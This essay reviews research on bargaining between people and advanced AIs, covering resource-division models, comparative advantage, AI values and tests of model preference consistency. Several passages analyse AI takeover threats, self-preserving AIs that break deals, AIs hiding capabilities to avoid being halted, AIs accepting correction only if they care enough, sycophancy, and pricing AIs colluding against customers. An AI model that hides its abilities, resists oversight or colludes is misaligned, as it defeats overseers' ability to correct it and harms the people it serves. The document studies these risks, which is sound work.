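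### Representatives, and AIs that care

People could try to build AIs that bargain on their behalf. A representative that negotiated as quickly as its opponents would remove the communication gap. It would only partly solve the problem of judging whether a deal is honest, because people who can't assess the deal may not be able to assess their representative's report on it either.

People already delegate to experts they can't fully check. Foresight lists the usual techniques: choose the agent carefully, inspect how it works, restrict what it may do, explain the request, reward cooperation and monitor the results. Each is easy to defeat alone, but one can make up for another's weakness. For example, restricting an AI's access doesn't stop it from misusing the access it has, but a well-designed reward may. People could also see how a representative handles many small deals before trusting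 it with a large one. But these techniques come from dealing with humans and ordinary software, and Foresight acknowledges that more capable AIs will require additional ones.

A representative would also help people less if the AI could do well by fighting. In the resource-division example, a representative that raised people from a fifth of the total bargaining power to half would double their share when conflict would leave both sides with nothing. But if the AI had its strong fallback from fighting, people would still get only about 5%. A representative also helps only those it represents, as in Hibbard's account of AIs that serve their owners.

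AIs that care about people would protect them without being instructed to. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves allow for this in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, where they write that coordinating AIs would leave nothing for humans "unless one of them already cares about us". Such an AI would count harm to people as a loss of its own and use its power to support their interests, so people would not need to take part in the negotiations or understand the deal. Whether several AIs that each care a little could together produce a good outcome is a separate question.

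People would have no veto over such an AI, though. It could trade their interests against its other goals, and it would act on its own idea of what is good for them. McCluskey's best analogy is the domestic cat. Although cats can't negotiate, they have trained humans to feed them, stroke them and pay for their medical care. But humans have also agreed among themselves to spay cats, and cats can't influence that decision.

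Competition might also make AIs care less about people. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* warns that AIs that spend part of their effort on people could be outgrown by those that spend everything on expansion. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources. One reinvests all its gains and grows by 10% a year, while the other gives a tenth of its gains to people and grows by 9%. After a century, the generous AI's share of their combined resources has fallen from half to about 29%. Millidge also describes a slower danger, in which AIs change their opinions as they learn from one another, and most of the changes move them further from what people want.

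He thinks, however, that a large enough proportion of aligned AIs could contain the occasional rogue, as societies contain criminals, if attack is not much easier than defence. An early agreement that fixed each AI's share of resources would also help, because the generous AI could then spend some of its share on people without falling further behind.

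## What would people get once AIs no longer need them?

A deal can be peaceful and efficient and still be a disaster for people. In the resource-division example, when the AI could get 0.9 by fighting, Nash's rule gave people about 5% of the resources and a utility of 0.21. Both sides preferred that deal to war, and it wasted nothing. But suppose that before the AI existed, people had all the resources and could do a fifth as much with each unit as they can under the deal. On the same utility curve, they had a utility of 0.63 then, so they lost two thirds of it.

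*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) distinguishes two benchmarks. The disagreement point is what a party has if bargaining fails. The no-interaction baseline is what it would have if the other party didn't exist, which for people means life before AI. Bargaining guarantees people only their disagreement point. An AI can push that point below the no-interaction baseline by attacking people, or just by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

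The distinction matters because many people hope that humans and AIs will always need each other. Biologists call a relationship a mutualism if it leaves both partners better off than they would be alone. Mohseni asks how long a mutualism between people and AIs could last as AIs become more capable.

### The model

Mohseni divides one unit of resources between people and an AI. People who get a share *x* have a payoff of 1 − *e*⁻ˢˣ, where *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and *s* was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. AI then raises *s*, for example through better medicine and technology. Five more quantities describe the two sides:

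- Capability, *κ*, is how much the AI can produce toward its own goal with all the resources and people's help.
- Independence, *θ*, is the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without people's help. It is 0 for an AI that can do nothing alone and 1 for an AI that gains nothing from people.
- Care, *α*, is the weight the AI gives to the human payoff. Its own output gets the remaining weight, 1 − *α*.
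- The costs of conflict are what each side loses if the talks fail: for people, a fraction of their old payoff, and for the AI, a fraction of the most it could produce.
- Bargaining power covers other advantages, such as patience and speed.

People need some minimum share to keep working and maintain their institutions. The AI produces *κ*(1 − *x*) if they get it and only *θκ*(1 − *x*) if they don't. The two sides settle on a share using the weighted version of Nash's rule.

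### What an AI that doesn't care would pay

Suppose resources in human hands have become 10 times as productive. People then need a tenth of the resources to match their old payoff. An AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only if this raises its own output. With an independence of 0.7, it can produce 70% of its maximum by taking everything and working alone. If it leaves people a tenth, and that is enough to keep them working, it produces 90%. It would rather work alone only if it had to give up more than 30%. With an independence of 0.95, it can produce 95% alone, so leaving people a tenth would reduce its output to 90%.

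The limit is an independence of 0.9. In general, an uncaring AI and people can both do better together than alone only if

*θ* < 1 − *h*,

where *h* is the share people need to match their old payoff, or the share they need to keep working if that is larger. The AI's capability doesn't appear in this condition. A more capable AI produces more with people's help, but it also produces more alone, in the same proportion.

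People may get less than a tenth even when the AI depends heavily on them. Suppose they need only 5% of the resources to keep working, and would lose half of their old payoff if the talks failed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power offers them 5%, which is worth 0.39 to them. They accept because failure would leave them with 0.32, even though their old payoff was 0.63. This can happen even if the AI could produce nothing without them. On one path of AI development that Mohseni computed, people need a third of the resources, so a suitable deal exists until the AI's independence reaches 0.67. But the AI's growing bargaining power pushes people below their old payoff when its independence is only about 0.34.

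Competition among AIs would help people up to a point. If two AIs both want people as partners, each raises its offer until winning their help is worth no more than losing it. People then get 30% with an independence of 0.7 and 5% with 0.95, however many AIs compete. Competition lets people collect the full value of their help but doesn't increase that value. AIs that are copies of one model may also bargain as a single party instead of bidding against each other.

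Competition among people lowers what they get. If several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until the supplier is no better off than if the talks had failed. A group does better only if it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the AI's supply of computing. This elite stays above its old payoff until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about it at all. When independence is only 0.5, everyone else needs the AI's care for them to be 0.81 to avoid falling below their old payoff. The gap comes from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and loses more in a conflict. People's average payoff could therefore rise while most people become worse off.

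People could also protect their share by threatening to do damage. An AI that gains nothing from them would leave them a tenth of what it could produce only if it would lose more than that should talks fail. Suppose people can do 2 units of damage. That is 20% of the output of an AI with a capability of 10, but 0.2% of the output of one with a capability of 1,000. Unless people's power to do damage grows as fast as the AI's capability, the share they can protect this way shrinks.

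*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. Bengio and colleagues expect a self-preserving AI to keep a deal with people only until it can take over. Similarly, two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each knows that attacking could lead to its own destruction, but the peace becomes fragile if one of them finds a reliable way to destroy the other.

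They also doubt that examples from nature are very reassuring. A predator that hunts its prey to extinction loses a source of food, but developers design AIs to do the things that people do. AIs may therefore be more like an invasive species, which competes with native species for the same niche and often leaves them with a smaller role, if they survive. This analogy fits best if AIs want the same resources as people.

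### Comparative advantage

The main economic reason to expect AIs to keep needing people is comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein illustrate it in *AI Rights for Human Safety* with a lawyer, Alice, who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice hires Betty even though she is faster herself, because doing the return would cost her $500 in lost fees.

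The same could be true of an AI that is better than people at everything. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It could maintain its own computers, but then it couldn't use the computing power that steers its repair robots to find primes. It might do better to hire human technicians in exchange for something it can produce easily, such as the formula for a vaccine. As the AI gets better at finding primes, its computing power becomes more valuable, and so does the technicians' help.

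The argument depends on which resource the AI is short of. Suppose a robot technician uses 2 units of energy and ties up 5 chips, while a human technician needs 10 units of energy to live and no chips. An AI short of chips would hire the human technician and free 5 chips. An AI short of energy would use the robot and save 8 units. In the second case, Salib and Goldstein write, the AI would have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." They hope that a very capable AI would remove the shortage instead, for example by developing fusion power.

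Mohseni accepts that comparative advantage may last but argues that it isn't enough. If people's work adds anything to the AI's output, the AI's independence is below 1. But to match their old payoff, people's work must be worth more to the AI than the share of resources they need. If their help adds 2% to what the AI can produce, it will give them at most 2% of the resources. That is too little if they need 10%, but it would be enough if resources in human hands had become 100 times as productive and 1% was also enough to keep people working.

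Horses show what can happen when a worker's labor is worth less than the cost of keeping the worker. Mohseni notes that most of the American population of horses and mules disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Unlike horses, people own property and make laws, but these protect people from an indifferent AI only if the AI has a reason to respect property and laws.

### Making trade worth more than war

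Salib and Goldstein think that legal rights for AIs could provide that reason. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma between people and an AI, a surprise attack gives the attacker 5,000 and the victim nothing. Each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does.

They argue that a contract not to fight would not solve the dilemma, because there might be no court left to enforce it after one side won. AIs would find it hard to trust a simple right not to be switched off, since it benefits them at people's expense and people could withdraw it later. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as an exchange of computing power for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful surprise attack, so both sides do better to keep trading.

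People and AIs may value future trades less than present ones, which this calculation leaves out. Salib and Goldstein say that including this discounting would generally increase the number of trades needed, but it could also make peace impossible. If each side values the next trade at less than 99.94% of the current one, even an endless series of trades is worth less than 5,000. With daily trades, the two sides could discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still prefer peace, but with one trade a year, almost any discounting would make an attack worthwhile.

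A more serious problem arises if both sides know that human work will eventually lose its value. Once fewer than 1,667 trades remain, attacking yields more than trading. If people expect the AI to attack at that point, they have a reason to attack first, and the AI has a reason to attack before they do. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their peaceful result requires a game with no fixed end. They also concede that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate, and that private-law rights would do little good if people's comparative advantage ran out.

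There is evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases each side had something to offer the other, so the evidence supports the model's account of trade but doesn't show what happens when one side has nothing left to offer.

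### Taxing people instead of robbing them

Thompson (2026) defends a more surprising kind of hope in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper considers a misaligned superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own and produce, to make paperclips. If people can punish theft at a reasonable cost, the AI buys the zinc. This leaves open what happens when the AI is too strong to punish.

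Suppose the AI can take 100 units of zinc this year by seizing everything. People then have little reason to mine, so it gets only 20 units in each later year. If it takes 60 units every year instead, people keep enough to make mining worthwhile. Taking 60 is better for the AI if it values next year's zinc more than half as much as this year's. Thompson compares such an AI to a rational autocrat, whose income depends on having productive subjects. If people can move their mines to a rival AI's territory, the threat of losing the mines similarly restrains the AI.

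Even an AI with only one chance to steal might pay for zinc instead. People could produce just enough for themselves, leaving nothing worth taking, and offer to mine more if the AI paid in advance. In this model, the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI or leave, and the AI cares little about the future. Thompson therefore warns that giving AIs short-term goals could backfire, even though some safety researchers propose this to make AIs less likely to seek power.

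The autocrat is a poor result by Mohseni's standard because it leaves people just enough to keep producing, much as an AI with all the bargaining power pays them 5% to keep working. Thompson applies the same logic to slavery, arguing that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education because healthy, educated slaves produce more. Thompson asks whether AIs would destroy humanity, while Mohseni asks whether people would be worse off than before. A world of taxed or enslaved people can therefore count as hopeful on Thompson's question and still be a terrible outcome.

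The patience that protects people from theft could also lead the AI to replace them. Suppose the AI gets 60 units of zinc a year by taxing people, but could spend 200 units on robots that would replace them and bring in 80 units a year from next year on. If it values each year's zinc at half the previous year's, the extra 20 units a year are worth 20 units to it today, so it keeps the people. At 95% instead of half, the extra zinc is worth 380 units today, so it buys the robots.

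Thompson's model has no such option. The AI wants human output throughout, and a footnote gives comparative advantage as the reason. Thompson discusses a self-sufficient AI only briefly, suggesting that it would have little reason to steal and that people could pay it to limit side effects such as pollution. But an AI that wants nothing from people would have no use for their payment, and one that did want some of their resources could take them.

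### When the strong buy nothing from the weak

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an economy in which people and superintelligent AIs end up not trading with each other. Each agent repeatedly spends its money on its own products or on those of others. The total amount of money is fixed, and each agent tries to maximize the value it gets per period in the long run.

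With two agents, it is worthwhile for one to buy from the other only if the other's products give it at least twice as much value per dollar as its own. Suppose each spends all its money on the other, so that each holds half of the total on average. If one starts spending only on itself while the other keeps buying from it, it ends up with all the money and so has twice as much to spend.

Cai and colleagues then consider two superintelligent AIs and two people, and assume that every buyer gets more value per dollar from an AI than from a person. The AIs never buy from people, so a dollar that a person spends on an AI never returns to either person. Anyone who kept buying from AIs would eventually run out of money. In equilibrium, the people buy only from themselves and each other, and the AIs contribute nothing to the people's welfare.

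This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model fixes the value of a dollar's worth of goods, so people can't win customers by lowering their prices. Comparative advantage usually works through such prices, as when Betty gets Alice's business by charging less than Alice's time is worth. The model also counts only long-run value per period, so if a person spent all her savings on a cure, it wouldn't count the years of health that followed.

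The result is also less bleak than the title suggests, because people still have an economy of their own, which leaves them roughly where they were before AI. Mohseni likewise accepts that people would keep their old payoff if an independent AI could get what it wanted without taking anything of theirs. But Cai and colleagues don't model competition for the land and energy a human economy needs. If AIs wanted those too, people might not be able to keep a separate economy going.

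### How much would the AI have to care?

Once an AI is fully independent and people can't threaten it, only its care for them can keep them as well off as before. In the earlier case where people need a tenth of the resources, an AI with a capability of 10 loses 1 unit of output by leaving them that tenth, and they get a payoff of 0.63. If its care for people is 0.61, it gives its own output a weight of 0.39. The loss (0.39 × 1) and the benefit to people (0.61 × 0.63) then count about equally. With any less care, the AI would rather keep everything.

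In general, Mohseni shows that care must be at least

*κh* / (*κh* + 0.63),

whatever rule the parties use to bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it needs somewhat more care than this minimum.

| AI's capability | Productivity in human hands | Share people need | Minimum care | Care needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
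| 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 0.99 | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.61 | 0.73 |

When capability rises to 1,000 and human productivity stays at 10, the AI gives up 100 units by leaving people a tenth of the resources, so it must be almost perfectly aligned. If human productivity rises just as fast, people need only a thousandth of the resources, so the AI still gives up 1 unit and the required care stays the same. These numbers depend on how one measures the two payoffs. But in any fixed units, the required care approaches 1 if the AI's use for resources keeps growing relative to people's. Mohseni calls this assumption of continued growth the premise of insatiable goals and accepts that it could be false, since people may need little to be satisfied.

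An AI must care even more if it cares about a measurable stand-in for human welfare. Suppose its care is 0.995, but only half of the measure reflects people's true payoff. It will then bargain like an AI with a care of 0.990, which is below the minimum of 0.994 for a capability of 1,000.

People may also want to be able to correct the AI, and being corrected affects an AI even if its goals are limited. Suppose control has a weight of 0.3 in people's payoff and, with full control, they would correct the AI with a probability of 0.3. If the AI has all the bargaining power and would fully achieve its goal when left alone, it will leave people in control only if its care for them is at least 0.5. If they would correct it with a probability of 0.9, its care must be at least 0.75. The AI can expect to achieve less of its goal under more effective oversight, so it has to care more about people to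 accept it.

The AI's care for people must also survive competition with other AIs. Mohseni compares AI variants that leave a tenth of their resources to people with variants that leave people nothing. Variants that keep more resources spread faster, so the selfish ones take over unless sanctions take more than a tenth of their resources on average. A sanction could be a fine, retirement by the developer, or a loss of customers.

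If AIs do the monitoring, sanctions weaken as selfish variants spread. Suppose a selfish variant at first expects to lose 0.25 of its resources. Once 60% of the AIs are selfish, only 40% are left to catch it, so its expected loss falls to 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. At that point it keeps as much as a generous variant. Selfish variants die out when they make up less than 60% of the AIs and take over when they make up more. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the AI population.

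If several AIs care about people, each may also rely on the others to support people, since it then gets what it cares about without giving anything itself. In Mohseni's model, the most caring AIs give first, and less caring ones contribute only after the more caring ones have given everything. The generous AIs therefore grow more slowly. If even one AI with resources isn't aligned enough to support people by itself, the human share eventually falls to or below the level people need to match their old payoff. The early agreement on fixed shares that Millidge suggested would prevent this decline.

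### Which assumptions drive the disagreement

The hopeful and pessimistic models differ most on whether people's work will stay valuable. Thompson, like Salib and Goldstein, shows why an AI might preserve people who produce something it wants, but none of them shows that the AI will keep wanting it. Mohseni assumes that AIs become more independent as they become more capable, because they may eventually do all human work and run the whole supply chain for computing. He acknowledges that new tasks for people could keep appearing, in which case AIs might never become fully independent. His theorems don't settle which will happen.

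People's work also has to be worth more than what they need to live on. They can keep a comparative advantage forever while their wages fall below the cost of living. Rapid growth helps, because it reduces the share of resources needed to maintain their old standard of living. This effect is limited because people will always need some land, food and energy.

If AIs become independent, what people get depends largely on whether the AIs compete with them for scarce resources. An AI that needs chips but has plenty of energy leaves more room for people than one that wants every source of energy. Independence removes an AI's reason to help people, but the AI would need something more, such as an insatiable goal, to have a reason to take what they have.

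Mohseni's argument is the most damaging to the hope that AIs would reach compromises good for people. Mohseni argues that people can lose even if the parties make a peaceful and efficient deal. This conclusion is conditional, though. People need not end up worse off than before if they keep some leverage, if AIs care enough, or if AIs can get what they want elsewhere.

### Securing terms while people have leverage

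People may be able to use their current leverage to secure terms that outlast it. Suppose an AI has a capability of 10 and still needs people, who hold 30% of the resources and can halt its further development. People use their resources 10 times as productively as they did before AI. If development continues, the AI's capability will rise to 1,000, people's productivity will rise to 100 times its pre-AI level, and the AI will no longer need them.

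The AI could promise to leave people a tenth of the resources forever. It would then produce 900 units instead of 7, and people would gain slightly, with a payoff of almost 1 instead of 0.95. But once the AI has grown, it can produce 1,000 units by breaking the promise. If people expect this, they halt development and both sides lose the gains. Fearon described this commitment problem between states, and here the AI is the rising power.

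An AI that cares somewhat about people doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Mohseni computed an example in which an AI's capability grows from 2 to 100, with many combinations of later independence and bargaining power. When the AI didn't care about people, they halted development in 65% of these cases, even though continuing could have benefited both sides. When its care was 0.8, they halted it in 86%, because a more caring AI gave them a better early deal and therefore more to lose. The problem disappeared only when care was above about 0.995.

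People also have to know when to halt. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, capable AIs have a reason to hide their abilities, unless hiding them has serious drawbacks for them or tests are likely to expose it. Even a well-aligned AI may hide its abilities if it values being allowed to continue. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. He would also track how much of the labour, chips and power that AIs use still depends on people, since this shows how much leverage people have left.

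An early promise helps only if something can enforce it later, such as safeguards in the AI's successors or a program that controls the disputed assets. If people have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself. Mohseni points out that relying on another AI depends on whether that AI cares about people, and that an internal constraint is a form of alignment. Early bargaining therefore can't replace alignment, but it can give people time to work on it and a chance to demand it.

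Some early terms could slow people's loss of leverage over AIs. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep all their activities private. They would also let an AI keep its rights only if it did not use its wealth to become more dangerous to people. The threat of a fine could deter an AI that owns property. People can impose these limits most easily while AIs still depend on them for chips, electricity and courts.

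## Would the AIs' own values favour moderate outcomes?

Mohseni's bleakest results depend on AIs having insatiable goals. An AI that wanted many different things, each up to a point, would have much less reason to take what people own, even if it no longer needed their work. Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that any truly intelligent AI would have many values of this kind. Millidge has a similar hope, but bases it on the competition among AIs that he described in his keynote.

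### Many values that check one another

Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, begins with living things. An animal survives only if it keeps its food, water, temperature and safety within certain limits, and evolution has given it many separate mechanisms for doing so. A bitter taste, for example, makes it spit out a poisonous berry. Each mechanism responds to its own part of the situation, and nothing combines their signals into a single score.

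These mechanisms often conflict, and Heylighen considers the conflict useful because when one value favours something extreme, the others tend to counteract it. A hungry person eats freely, but remembers their diet once the hunger fades. An animal approaching food runs away if it hears a twig crack.

Language models have no bodies to keep alive, but Heylighen argues that they pick up human values from text. A model learns to continue billions of human documents, whose writers mostly said things that readers would find true and acceptable, so it learns what people value along with what they know. If asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, he says, a model would plan a factory, perhaps with new materials. He puts the probability that it would suggest using human bodies as raw material at zero, even if that were possible in principle.

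This contradicts the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that an agent's intelligence places no limit on which goals it could have. Heylighen replies that values can't be separated from knowledge in real intelligence, because an agent needs values to decide what deserves its attention. He also sees no reason for language models to want power, since developers and users select AIs for being useful, whereas natural selection favoured animals that competed for resources.

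Heylighen makes an exception for AIs that can copy themselves. If the best copiers spread, AIs could evolve values of their own and compete with people for things like electricity. The AIs in the cooperation argument have their own goals and bargain for resources for themselves, so they resemble the AIs he warns about more than the assistants he finds reassuring.

### Could a single-minded AI work out its plans?

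Heylighen also argues that an AI with only one goal could never work out how to pursue it. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. That makes 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, more than any computer could evaluate.

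Researchers call this difficulty the frame problem. Heylighen argues that values solve it by ruling out most options at once. An AI that cared only about paperclips would lack these filters. To remove every obstacle to its plans, it would have to list them all, from termites to sunspots, find the best remedy for each, and work out how the remedies affect one another.

Chess is an awkward example for this argument. Chess programs, whose only aim is to win, beat every human player. They estimate which moves are promising and ignore most of the others, so they don't have to examine 10⁸⁸ sequences. Heylighen describes such shortcuts but doubts that they carry over easily from one kind of problem to another.

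Mathematics raises the same difficulty for Heylighen. There are as many possible 500-word proofs as 500-word answers, yet by late 2026 AI systems had proved some of the most famous open conjectures. Heylighen had anticipated this objection in August, arguing that mathematics is a closed world with fixed rules. He argued that people, markets and the weather are much less predictable, so extra intelligence helps less with them. He cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which AI agents did significantly worse than people at open-ended research.

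But unpredictability limits everyone's plans, including people's. A paperclip maximiser would only need a better plan than its opponents, not the best possible one. It would need to know what is relevant to making paperclips, but it could learn that from human text without adopting the writers' aims, just as a general can study what an enemy cares about and still want to defeat him. Heylighen gives a good reason to expect that an AI trained on human text will start out with many human values, but a much weaker reason to think that nobody could build a capable AI with a single goal.

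### Many values can still lead to an extreme

Having many values is not enough to make an agent moderate. Suppose an AI values knowledge, art and friendship, and each unit of resources adds 1.00 to its utility if spent on knowledge, 0.99 if spent on art and 0.98 if spent on friendship. If these returns never fall, the AI spends everything on knowledge. If the utility from each value instead grows with the square root of the resources spent on it, with the same weights, the AI spends about a third on each. The balance comes from diminishing returns, as it did in the bargaining examples. Without them, an AI with a fourth value would still spend everything on whichever value gave the highest return.

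Heylighen could object that this AI adds up its values, which living things don't do. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that AI systems built on optimisation do something very similar. It describes a failure called boundary trading, in which a system weighs a value that should be a fixed limit against its other values. Its main example is sycophancy, where a model gives up some honesty to tell users what they want to hear. A more capable AI might likewise know that it shouldn't harm people, but do so if the gain were large enough.

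An AI could also have many values without valuing people. It might balance discovery, order, beauty and the survival of other AIs, and produce a varied and moderate future without humans. Heylighen would reply that models learn from human text, which is full of concern for people. That reply holds only if the concern survives any later training.

### Could competition teach AIs to cooperate?

Millidge considers the case that worries Heylighen, in which many AIs copy themselves and compete for resources. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* describes the usual fear that such competition would eliminate every value that doesn't help an AI spread. Mohseni's generous AIs, for example, lose ground to selfish ones.

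Millidge responds that many species of plankton live in much the same water, feed on the same sunlight and compete fiercely, yet no one species has replaced the rest. An organism that puts energy into one ability has less for others, so species specialise. When one species becomes common, others gain by evolving ways to counter it.

Millidge argues that human values came from competition too. A group whose members help one another can beat individuals who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. Anger leads people to punish cheats, and envy leads them to resist large gaps in power. Cultures turned these drives into ideals such as honour and justice, and into institutions such as democracy, which let large groups work together. Other mammals share many of the drives, so Millidge thinks a society of AIs might develop something similar.

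He expects this only under certain conditions, and gives reasons why AIs might not meet them.

| Condition | Why it encourages cooperative values | Why AIs may not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one member | Gaps in ability may become very large |
| Gains from trade | Both sides do better by dealing than by fighting | AIs with single, opposed goals have little to trade |
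| Repeated dealings and reputation | Cheating today costs an agent partners tomorrow | AIs may merge, so there may be no lasting separate partners |
| Cheating is possible | Many values exist to discourage and punish it | AIs that read each other's minds may make it impossible |
| Limited computation | A rule like "don't steal" saves working out each case | AIs may be able to calculate exactly when betrayal pays |

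AIs would also have some advantages over people. They could exchange thoughts directly, remember each other's behaviour for much longer, and expect to keep meeting far into the future. Millidge therefore thinks they might cooperate much more than people do.

However, the abilities that make cooperation easy could make cooperative values unnecessary. People value honesty partly because they can't read each other's minds. AIs that could read each other's code, like the programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, could keep every agreement without valuing honesty. The easier it is for AIs to make binding deals, the less reason there is to expect that dealing with one another will give them values like ours.

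### Would their cooperation include people?

Several people who commented on the transcript of Millidge's talk accepted that AIs might cooperate, but doubted that this would help humanity. One compared the AIs to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements. The commenter said this is useful to people, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another expected fast-copying, selfish AIs to exploit people's habit of cooperating even when it doesn't benefit them, and thought the interesting cooperation would begin only after people were gone. Someone else pointed out that human goodness developed among beings of similar power, and that our treatment of other species is not encouraging.

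The most probing objection came from a commenter who distinguished caring about a friend from finding friendship useful. The commenter had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years but switched soon after someone suggested a better one. An AI that had learned to cooperate because cooperation was useful could drop the habit just as easily. Human friendship is more durable because evolution made people care about their friends for the friends' own sake. Developers might be able to train AIs to care in that way, but people would then be relying on the training, and competition could still erode the AIs' care.

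Millidge mostly agreed, answering that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but doesn't do so reliably. He still suspects that many competing systems would end up cooperating, though he conceded that this cooperation need not involve people or resemble what they consider good. His argument therefore supports the second premise, that AIs would make and keep agreements, much more than the fourth, that human values would carry weight in those agreements.

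Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, doubt that AIs would cooperate even to that extent if developers keep training them as they do now. They call today's methods solipsistic because a model learns in a world that doesn't react to it. It is trained on fixed text, then on scores from a fixed program, and its developers evaluate it with fixed tests. Once released, it acts among people, institutions and other AIs that respond to what it does. The more it exploits patterns in old data, the more reason they have to change their behaviour, and the sooner those patterns disappear.

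One imagined scenario takes place on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Competing reservation AIs make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices to match the apparent demand. Tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants, and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although every AI did its job well.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that a superintelligence might have trouble predicting how others would respond, because nobody has data on how the world reacts to a system that has never existed, and because people change their behaviour in response to predictions about them. They add that people may reject even a correct decision if they had no say in it. Such rejection would matter less to AIs that no longer needed anyone's acceptance.

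They agree with Millidge that competition can produce cooperation, under conditions close to his. The same partners must meet repeatedly and recognise each other, cheats must face punishment, and selection must have time to work before the damage mounts. They think AI deployment breaks these conditions because, for example, developers can retrain a system or release it through a shell company, so a bad reputation may not follow it.

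Their evidence includes experiments in which pricing AIs learned to keep prices above the competitive level or divide markets among themselves. Those AIs got along with each other at their customers' expense. Trivedi and colleagues would not call this cooperation, because they use the word for the process by which a whole society reaches good arrangements. For the argument about compromise, though, it is a small example of AIs that satisfy the second premise but not the fourth.

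Trivedi and colleagues argue against a training method, so developers could respond by changing it. The researchers recommend testing AIs with partners that adapt to them, and designing institutions that make cooperation worthwhile.

### How consistent are the preferences of today's models?

Bargaining theory assumes that each party has stable preferences, and researchers have begun to check whether language models do. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that models choose consistently between outcomes and that larger models are more consistent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this more stringently in *Incoherent Values?* (2026).

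They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote six variations of each, three with less of what made the outcome worth choosing and three with more. A set about saving endangered species might run from one species to many. Each model then compared the original and its six variations with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model that prefers saving ten species to some other outcome should also prefer saving twenty, so it should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

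Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these seven-step series passed on average. The best result was 80.1%, from Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, so they could tell which versions were better. The test is strict, since a single small dip fails a series. Most series did rise overall.

Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that larger models are more consistent. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4-Mini passed 74.3% of the time and the full-size GPT-5.4 only 58.6%. Reasoning made a bigger difference, raising the pass rate of the smallest model in that family from 25.3% to 58.2%. The models that reasoned were most consistent about life and species (89%) and least consistent about personal freedom (39%). Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in human writing, which fits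 Heylighen's claim that models absorb people's conflicting values.

But an inconsistent AI could still take extreme positions. It might insist on freedom in one negotiation and, just as strongly, on security in the next. The other parties would also find it hard to tell which deals it would keep.

Models look more orderly in simpler tests. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a utility ranking to each of seven models in four subject areas, including animals and policy. The rankings predicted 94.4% of further choices, though the paper also reports a gap between these preferences and how the models behave. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models almost never preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. They did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a preference between two options should not depend on what other options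 are available. Nash assumed a related condition for bargainers. If models violate it, their deal could depend on which rejected options they saw during the negotiation.

An AI that represents people must also judge what they want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgements of people's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much someone would pay. No single utility function could reproduce the answers well. A representative with this weakness might make inconsistent concessions, even if it faithfully tried to serve its client.

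### Do models prefer a safe middle to a gamble?

A party that dislikes risk moves a bargain towards a moderate outcome. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk preferences of nine recent models and several older ones from their choices. In the basic test, a model chose between a coin toss for 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount, which ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. The smallest sure amount it chose over the coin toss shows how much it will give up to avoid risk.

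The switching point was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A model that only compares averages switches between 9 and 10, so GPT-5.6's figure means it had no aversion to risk. The choices of newer models from several companies also depended less on what they were gambling with. Realistic details shifted the choices of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13 of 21 situations, but shifted those of Gemini 3.8 Flash in only one, which involved a pension fund's investments.

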